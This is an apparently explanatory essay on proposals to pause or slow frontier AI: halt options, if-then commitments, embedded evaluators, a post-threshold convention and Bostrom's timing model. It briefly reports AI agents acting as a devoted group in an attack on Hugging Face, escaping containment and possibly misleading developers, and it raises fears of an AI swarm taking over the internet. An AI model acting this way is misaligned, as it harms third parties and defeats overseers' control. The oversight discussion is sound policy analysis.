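The ability to halt also depends on agreements with other states, because governments are unlikely to accept a long halt unless they can tell that their rivals have stopped too. Barnett suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centres are and what their latest systems can do. Neither country would have to promise a halt, and both would practise exchanging sensitive information before they needed to negotiate one.

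### What the option is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows when waiting with the option to halt is better than halting at once. Suppose there is a 30% chance that continued development is dangerous, which would cause a loss of 100. A halt always prevents the danger but causes a loss of 20, and building the option to halt causes a loss of 2. Warning signs appear in 80% of the dangerous cases and, as false alarms, in 10% of the safe ones. A government with the option halts whenever it sees a warning.

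If nobody ever halts, the expected loss is 30% of 100, or 30. If the government always halts, the loss is 20. If it builds the ability to halt and uses it only after a warning, it sees a warning in 31% of cases, made up of 24% real dangers and 7% false alarms. Halting in those cases adds 6.2 to the expected loss. In another 6% of cases the danger is real but no warning comes, which adds 6. Building the ability to halt adds 2, for a total expected loss of 14.2.

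The calculation also shows why people who disagree about whether to halt might agree on building the ability to do so. The next table changes only the chance of danger.

| Chance of danger | Never halt | Halt now | Build the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 14.2 |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 24.4 |

If they had to choose now, someone who puts the danger at 10% would continue and someone who puts it at 30% would halt. Both do better by building the ability to halt and deciding later whether to use it. On these figures, that is the best choice for anyone who puts the danger between about 6% and 47%. Above that range, waiting for a warning is too risky, and people who want a ban first are right given their own estimate of the danger.

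They might also be right at 30%. If warning signs catch only 50% of real dangers, the option's expected loss rises to 21.4, compared with 20 for a certain halt. The two are equal when the signs catch about 56%. The margin is small enough that details can reverse the result. For example, a halt today would need machinery too, and including it would raise the certain halt's expected loss from 20 to 22, slightly worse than the option's.

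Two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and what would be lost by halting, and still disagree about a ban because one trusts warning signs more than the other does. Nobody has measured how often such signs would appear in time. Barnett doubts that governments would recognise a point of no return before passing it, and his institute favours an early halt.

Supporters of a ban and supporters of building the option to halt would begin with much of the same work. The six-stage route to a treaty that Scher and colleagues sketched also starts with tracking chips. The two groups disagree about whether companies should keep training more capable models while governments do that work.

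### An unused option decays

The calculation assumes that the halt works whenever the government orders it. Barnett's main concern is that it might not, because a halt gets harder to enforce the longer the government waits. Chips spread to more countries and smaller owners. Developers learn to train one model across many separate sites. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates he cites.

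If the computation needed to train a given model fell tenfold each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^24 after three years. The largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored could perform that many operations in two years.

Training a dangerous model would damage the option to halt more than any of these trends would. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a foreign government that no copies remained.

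Suppose that, in the invented example, an ordered halt sometimes fails but still causes a loss of 20. If it fails more than about one time in four, having the option to halt is worse than a halt that is certain to happen and works.

Supporters reply that governments can cheaply slow the loss of their ability to halt AI development by limiting sales of chipmaking equipment, keeping chips in large data centres and starting to develop monitoring technology now. Barnett also thinks some obstacles to a halt are reversible, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections or the political influence of AI companies. But he considers the loss of that ability almost irreversible once better training methods are known or somebody has trained a dangerous model.

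This reply is awkward for people who want to stay neutral about a halt. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more harmful successor, and several companies are trying to automate AI research. If he is right, governments can keep the option of halting only by stopping companies before they build such a model, which means using that option.

### Governments could abuse it

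A government with the power to stop dangerous AI could also use it against AI it dislikes. One version of this worry, which Winter and Bullock call "Giving the Government a Hammer", is that officials with new powers may find reasons to use them. They take it seriously because they think the Department of War abused emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The Pause Button could also be abused internationally if whoever issued the chip licences threatened to shut down another country's data centres over an unrelated quarrel.

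Winter and Bullock reply that collecting information and hiring experts gives officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. This is a fair defence of their own proposals, which leave out emergency powers, but a weaker defence of a power to halt.

A better reply for supporters of building this ability is that governments already stop AI companies, but without clear rules. In June the Commerce Department disclosed no specific national security finding to justify its order. Anthropic objected, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could require officials to publish their evidence, let a court review it and make each order expire unless renewed.

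The hardware can also divide power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that releasing a locked model might require joint approval from several parties. Chip licences could instead require several countries to agree before anyone withheld one, though that would also slow an emergency halt. These protections reduce the danger of abuse, but a government willing to defy its courts could also ignore the protections.

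### Preparing can become an excuse for delay

A company can spend years supporting an option to halt without slowing down. Amodei signed the July letter and still opposes a pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the letter clause by clause and accused its signers of softening the danger. He thought engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse would close it immediately. He also objected to the claim that society needed time to "strengthen oversight", because he couldn't see how oversight would control a self-improving machine.

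Mowshowitz, who shares much of Soares's concern, defended the letter as about the strongest statement so many senior employees would sign. He also argued that preparation need not replace action. Companies could prepare for a coordinated slowdown while the law required any company that failed its own safety tests to stop training until it passed. A ban with no means of enforcement would also cause delay, because someone would still have to find the chips before the ban could work.

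The excuse is hardest to use when the people preparing also commit to a condition for stopping. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect once a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require a halt once a model can do a specified share of AI research unaided. Companies could continue until then but could not keep postponing the decision. But they would first have to agree on the condition, and the signers of the July letter did not propose one.

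## The case for slowing down in steps, each with a check

AI companies have been writing their own conditions for stopping since 2023. Each company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards needed to handle them. It promises to stop if tests show a model has one of those abilities before the safeguards are ready, and to wait until they are. According to Anthropic, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first such policy, and more than 16 companies had committed to similar plans by the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

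These "if-then" commitments replace one large decision about superintelligence with many small ones. Suppose a company promises that if a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it won't release the model without a filter that blocks such requests. A sceptic can agree to this because he expects no model to reach that level, and a worried colleague can agree because she expects one next year. The company checks each new model for this ability and can release a model that has it as soon as the filter works.

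The weakness is that the company writes the condition, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the wording. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, so the 2023 promise that Sanders quoted to Amodei in August was no longer in force. Amodei later gave the general argument against stopping alone, which is that authoritarian powers may build the technology if a careful company doesn't. That argument is serious, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, and a promise to stop protects people only if the company keeps it while rivals continue.

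### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan, published on 12 September 2026, deals with this problem by trying to get the rivals to take part. His earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared frontier models to airliners. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of training compute, and the government could block or reverse its release. He thought tougher rules might be necessary later, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported it.

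Three months later, Amodei thought testing was no longer enough. AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The July attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, because OpenAI's agents had acted as a devoted group and some had sacrificed themselves for its success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

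Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He said explicitly that this pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

| Step | What it involves | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside each company, check its safety practices and report incidents | METR staff have worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators |
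| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord on audits, which contains no speed limit |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He modelled it on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. The other two steps depend on this one, since no company is likely to slow down just because a rival says it has.

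The second step may violate competition law, because companies that agree to hold back their products may be acting as a cartel. Amodei therefore wants the government to help with the forms of coordination that are legally difficult. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement that slows everyone down also protects whoever is ahead. But without some legal permission, companies that sincerely want to slow down together may not be able to.

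Amodei doesn't insist on this order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

### What the other companies answered

Musk posted "Dario is right". Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing its AI development. The week before, OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

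Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but thought parts of the plan needed another look. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported independent evaluators but was less enthusiastic about the rest. He wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster, with control held by more than "a handful of entities".

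Support was therefore widest for admitting evaluators, the step that burdens a company least. The White House accord of 29 September likewise covers audits but not the speed of development. The government was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### What Anthropic has carried out

METR's team began work at Anthropic on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, and stayed for eleven weeks. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

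The terms improved during the autumn. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier, lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it made no redactions. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team now had access like an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto over this team's findings, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It kept the right to redact sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may tell readers when Anthropic has redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depend on it.

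Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less detached than a nonprofit. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or settled who should pay them.

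On 30 November Amodei announced two measures that slow AI development. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security and safety work by then. It used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

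The second measure is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributed the gap to commercial pressure. He has said the company may lengthen the wait.

### How a waiting period limits speed

A two-week wait adds little at today's pace. If a new generation of models takes six months, the wait makes that about 8% longer. It matters more if the loop speeds up. Suppose the hypothetical company described at the start needs one new model for each step, and that its first step takes six months and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The company would complete any number of steps within a year without a wait, but with a two-week wait every step would take at least two weeks.

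| Wait after each model | Most new generations in a year | Time for the first ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Just under 12 months |
| 14 days | 26 | About 17 months |
| 60 days | 6 | About 32 months |
| 90 days | 4 | About 42 months |

Even a short wait between generations prevents the extreme case in which AI improves without limit in a few months. But no legislature could keep up with 26 generations in a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give a government roughly enough time to hold hearings.

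The figures overstate the policy's effect because they are based on the assumption that research stops during the wait. In practice, a company can keep working with its previous model. It also decides for itself which models "advance the frontier", and other companies don't have to wait.

Amodei wants to put such limits into law, along with duties to assess risks and admit evaluators. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

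### Do the steps ever add up to a stop?

Slowing down delays a dangerous system rather than preventing it, and makes the system less dangerous if people use the time well. At half the speed, a superintelligence due in two years arrives in four. Amodei accepts this because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

A series of checks can lead to a stop only if a model can fail one and failing has consequences. Embedded evaluators can report a failure but can't order a response. The law Amodei proposed in June would let the government block a model's release, but the company could still use the model in its own research, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. The delay to Anthropic's next training run comes closer to a check that could lead to a stop. It would become an indefinite pause if the company were never satisfied with its safeguards,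 though Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied.

A series of small risks can also add up to a large one. If ten successive models each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and regulators approve anything below 2%, every model passes, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10%. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for estimating both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. If regulators looked only at the added risk, the problem would be worse, because every company could pass by pointing to the others' models while the total danger grew.

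Supporters of steps reasonably reply that each check produces evidence about a real system. People deciding in 2026 whether to allow superintelligence have to guess what it will be like, whereas evaluators can examine the next model and find out whether last year's safety methods still work on it. If the law also required companies to justify each new training run before starting it, a series of checks would look much like a ban with conditions for lifting it. Amodei's steps don't go that far, because the next model goes ahead unless someone with the power to delay it finds a reason to.

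### Can companies judge their own thresholds?

Anthropic's July 2026 policy set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that a company crosses it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x.

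METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already met it.

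More careful measurement wouldn't have settled whether the company had crossed the line, which was drawn at a speed-up of 2. METR's own estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, as Bot Mutiny reported. The result therefore depends on who decides the doubtful cases, and a company under commercial pressure will tend to give itself the benefit of the doubt, even if everyone involved is honest.

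Companies also miss things. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, says the company's August report disclosed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months. The summary also says that models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests for automated research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body created to hold it to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the report, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it had not.

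Embedded evaluators are supposed to correct this, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

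METR's record is better evidence against the first of these complaints than against the others. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's November review contradicted the company again. METR is evidently willing to disagree in public, but it can't compel Anthropic to act on its findings. Anthropic can also choose who tests its models. White reported that in September the company decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute.

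### The "Race to the Top"

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defends Anthropic's choice to build the technology whose dangers it warns about. He calls the strategy a "Race to the Top" and argues that a company that adopts a safer practice attracts better staff, so its competitors copy the practice, and that a leading company has the most influence. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing this against its influence.

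Altman's promise to copy the embedded evaluators, made within two days of the September essay, is a fair example of this influence. But admitting evaluators is a small burden for a company. Competition gives a company much less reason to copy a practice that would make it lose its lead, and Anthropic went public in November, so it now has shareholders who will notice any delay. Amodei seems to accept this, since his essay, according to Stanton, warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. He proposes legislation, but until it passes, outsiders have to trust the companies a good deal.

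### A convention when the threshold is crossed

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an if-then commitment for governments instead of companies. In *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026), a note for the research organisation Forethought, he suggests that the United States promise to pause frontier AI development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI speeds up technological progress enormously.

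Governments would agree on guideline indicators, such as AI benchmarks, investment in AI and economic statistics, but a panel of leading experts would make the final decision on whether the threshold had been reached. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before one country is so far ahead that others can no longer put pressure on it. He also wants it to come late enough for ordinary politicians to see what is happening and for AI to help with the deliberations.

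During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on further AI development and on issues that few laws yet cover, such as who may claim resources in space, how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and what rights digital minds should have. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates, though MacAskill expects the United States would still make the final decisions. If a month proved too short, the convention could extend the pause.

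Unlike Amodei's steps, this plan includes an actual stop and a judge from outside the company. A panel could have ruled on whether a speed-up of 1.9 was close enough to 2. The plan also turns a gradual change into a single event with a date, which politicians and campaigners can prepare for. A month's pause is short enough that a country with a longer lead would stay ahead.

MacAskill presents the plan as a sketch and concedes several weaknesses. A country on the verge of overwhelming power has little reason to stop, or to honour the treaties afterwards. He replies that a pause would reduce the risk of theft or attack by frightened rivals, and that political leaders may also fear the upheaval. The panel could also declare an intelligence explosion that never comes, or wait for one while slower dangers build up.

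Timing may be the hardest problem. If AI improved from week to week, the decisive changes would happen while delegates were still travelling. MacAskill thinks change that fast is very unlikely, but suggests that the pause could begin automatically once the panel declared the threshold crossed. One month is also very little time to write several treaties. He expects much of the work to be done while the convention is being planned, as happens with the constitutions of new countries. Governments would therefore have to start drafting while they still disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was coming.

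## The case for a short, late pause, and the case for none

MacAskill wants a month's pause so that governments can negotiate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), also favours a short, late pause, but to make an almost finished system safer. Bostrom argues that people alive today should often accept a large risk of extinction rather than wait decades to reduce it to a small one. This surprised some of his admirers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the danger widely known.

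He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the risk of a fatal heart attack builds up day by day. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. On this view, people who refuse to build it still face danger, because most of them will die within a few decades anyway.

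### The choice between now and never

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it would kill everyone now living, and the loss of all later generations doesn't make it worse. He doesn't claim that this is the whole of ethics, and he leaves the interests of future people for later work.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he assumes everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years as long as x is below 97%.

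That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If medicine added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The acceptable risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. With a discount of 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas make 1,400 years worth about 33 years today and 40 years worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk drops to about 44%.

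### How long to wait

Superintelligence could be launched later rather than now or never, and safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people also die each year from ordinary causes, so people have an average of 40 years left to live.

During the first year of waiting, the risk of dying in the launch falls from 50% to 45%, a gain of 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is only 1.25 points and the wait is clearly worth it. The gain shrinks each year and the loss grows, until they balance after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

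The best wait is (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)], where p is the initial risk, r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces it (0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year), and m and n are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In the example, waiting 9.4 years gives an expected remaining life of about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching at once. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would die during the wait.

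*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives results for the same case under further assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before | 8.4 years |

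Discounting lengthens the wait because the centuries people could gain count for less. A better life after the launch gives them more reason to launch sooner. The last row allows for caution, since few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that could double their remaining years. Even then, the launch goes ahead at a risk of 20.6%.

The best length of wait also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If research removed only a thousandth of the risk each year, launching immediately would be best in the simplest version of the model, even with an initial risk of 50%, because waiting would barely reduce it. Very fast research also shortens the wait, because it soon removes most of the risk. In the model, long waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and research is fairly slow but still useful.

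Bostrom then considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose from an early one. He concludes that prioritising these groups favours launching sooner, though he gives no figure. Someone who thinks a person has had a full life by about 70 would reach the opposite conclusion, because the young would have far more to lose from an early launch than the old would have to gain. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years in old age seem less valuable now only because old age brings illness and loneliness.

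### Hurrying there, then stopping

The worked case assumes that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks this research will go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. Amodei makes much the same point in his remark about studying human psychology through bacteria.

One of Bostrom's scenarios begins when such a system is ready. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, then 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. A risk that starts at 50% falls to about 35% after the first period and 26% after the second. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, because further waiting would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the delay. With an initial risk of 5%, the best pause is only three and a half months.

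If that system is still five years away and safety research is slow in the meantime, it is better in the model to reach it sooner, so that the period of fast research can begin. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But even the best choice in the 50% case is a launch with about a one in four chance of killing everybody. Bostrom also chose the rates of progress himself, and nobody has measured how much safer researchers could make such a system in its first few months. Without a burst of progress then, the case for rushing towards it is much weaker.

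A developer that can test its system should use the results to decide when to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause by about a year and a half and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The imagined tests can usually pick out a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Bostrom warns that a badly made pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help more. Development could move to less careful countries, or into military projects if governments exempt them. Chips and methods might keep improving while training is stopped, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends. The pause might also never end. He is less worried about a leading company pausing and giving up part of its own lead, because that needs no enforcement agency and ends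 when a rival catches up. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Would a pause break the momentum?

People who oppose any pause worry instead that development might not recover from one. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous essay by wolajacy (2026) on the forum LessWrong, attributes AI progress to two forces: Moore's law, the slow, long-running improvement in computer chips, and investment, which works quickly but depends on debt prices and the mood of the market. Wolajacy argues that progress looks exponential because companies are now spending so much, and cites a chart in which that pattern disappears after adjusting for spending.

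Investors pay for the next data centre because they expect the next model to earn more than the last. A pause would remove that expectation, while loans for existing data centres would still fall due. If investors leave, they may not come back when a government lifts the restrictions. wolajacy therefore expects a pause to bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest, with only Moore's law left to drive progress.

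An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose spending on training doubles every year and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. Training compute then grows a hundredfold in about four and a half years. If spending stays flat, the same increase takes about thirteen years.

But progress also comes from better methods, as well as from investment and chips. Even by the lowest estimate Barnett cites, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, they would make up for the missing hundredfold increase in about four years. An investment slump would slow this work too, because researchers need money and computers to find such methods, but progress would not depend on Moore's law alone. AI now also contributes to progress by doing research itself.

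The momentum argument also conflicts with Bostrom's fear of a sudden leap after a pause. If investors stop buying chips and funding research, fewer unused chips and methods will be available for a leap when the pause ends, whereas development can restart quickly if companies keep accumulating both. Either could happen, but opponents of a pause can't treat both as likely outcomes of the same pause.

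In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that society would take an extremely long time to restart AI development after a pause. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case you can never get warm again. This answers the claim that superintelligence would never arrive well, but it doesn't help a 75-year-old who would die during a fifteen-year slump. The momentum argument is therefore still partly persuasive for anyone who accepts Bostrom's way of counting.

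The argument is also weaker against a late pause than against an immediate one, because a company that already has the system it wants to study no longer needs years of growing investment to build it.

Other opponents of an immediate pause think it is too early. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who holds this view, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wants a substantial slowdown. Erdil puts the chance that runaway progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil agrees that society needs a plan, so his position leaves room for a later pause if its supporters can answer Patel's question about what the pause would be for.

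### Counting the deaths

Bostrom and wolajacy both cite the deaths that would occur while the world waits. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people would die during a six-month pause, and about 2.4 million during the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. Not all of these deaths would be preventable, and any cures a superintelligence provided might take years to reach everyone. But launching it a day later would still delay those cures by a day.

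Supporters of a pause should accept that this is a real drawback. But a pause can be worthwhile even if it improves safety only slightly. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average. That is more than the 62 million people who die in a year. A year's pause therefore saves lives overall if it reduces the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

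Those 62 million deaths are about 0.75% of the world's population, but Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. He reaches the higher figure by assuming the same risk of death at every age. With the actual death rate, his formula gives a wait of about 20 years in the first version of the worked case, instead of 9.4. Twenty years is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, the model considerably overstates how many people would die during a short wait.

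Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, answer the argument that delay would lose lives in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people who want to escape death would have better odds with brain preservation than with superintelligence. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

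Better medicine could also arrive without superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader complained that Bostrom had treated this as a side issue. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait, but said it had been slow so far. He added that weaker AI might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late. In his 50% scenario, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if ordinary death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch.

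### If future generations count

The recommended wait changes most when the calculation includes future people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the risk from launching with the background risk that humanity dies out from some other cause. Ordinary deaths matter much less in this model, because a civilisation can outlive all its present members. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety research again removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Binder's rule is to wait until the AI risk is about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 50%, that takes roughly 38 years, about four times as long as in Bostrom's simplest version.

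Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of recklessness for first publishing the calculation that leaves out future people. He adds that people alive today care about more than their own life expectancy. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds a superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

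Bostrom replied to similar complaints on LessWrong that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the final answer, but that it may be part of a more plausible position. He also thinks governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but governments that neglect the distant future may still object to ending humanity's future altogether.

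Some people who care about the distant future also oppose delay. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that if AI replaced humanity, AI systems might build a valuable civilisation, whereas most other ways of going extinct would leave none. This weakens the case for waiting only if such a civilisation would contain something worth having, such as conscious beings with good lives, and nobody knows whether it would. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that some of the best futures may be impossible without advanced AI. That is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weak one to waiting 38 years, if development can resume afterwards.

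Bostrom's model also treats death as the worst that can happen. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion worried that a superintelligence might obey a few powerful people and leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Anyone who thinks that outcome is at all likely, and worse than death, should accept less risk than Bostrom's formulas allow, even if they count only people alive today.

### Stopping with rivals close behind

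A company that delays its pause until the last moment can't pause for long if its rivals are close behind. Bostrom concedes that the leading developers are only a few months apart and that nobody can clearly tell who is ahead. In his 50% scenario, a company with a two-month lead could reduce the risk to about 41% before a rival caught up. With a lead of three and a half months, it could reduce the risk to 35%, but the best pause would take more than a year.

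Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan he calls "burning the lead". Companies that take safety seriously pause together, use their most advanced AI to study alignment, and release a superintelligence just before their less careful rivals do. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but struggles to think of a better one if governments can't agree on a global pause. It depends on the companies knowing how far behind their rivals are, when those rivals have good reason to hide their progress. If the companies overestimate their lead by two months, a less careful rival could release a superintelligence first.

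A company could reduce that danger by stopping early on the condition that others follow. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that the company move its researchers to alignment and products during the pause, and resume training if the others don't stop. He warns, though, that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do. A last-minute pause would force them to do so.

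As another option, Bostrom suggests a brief agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. Governments couldn't arrange those inspections in the two months a company might have, so even a last-minute pause would require them to start now on building the ability to halt training.

The last moment to pause may also be close. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody slows down. He warns that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, people who want a late pause are asking for nearly the same thing as those who want one soon.

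### Holding a system before deployment

The case for a late pause depends on the danger coming mainly from launching the system. But even before launch, a system in a company's data centre can mislead its developers, be stolen or escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Bostrom recognises that companies may deploy AI gradually, with no single moment of launch.

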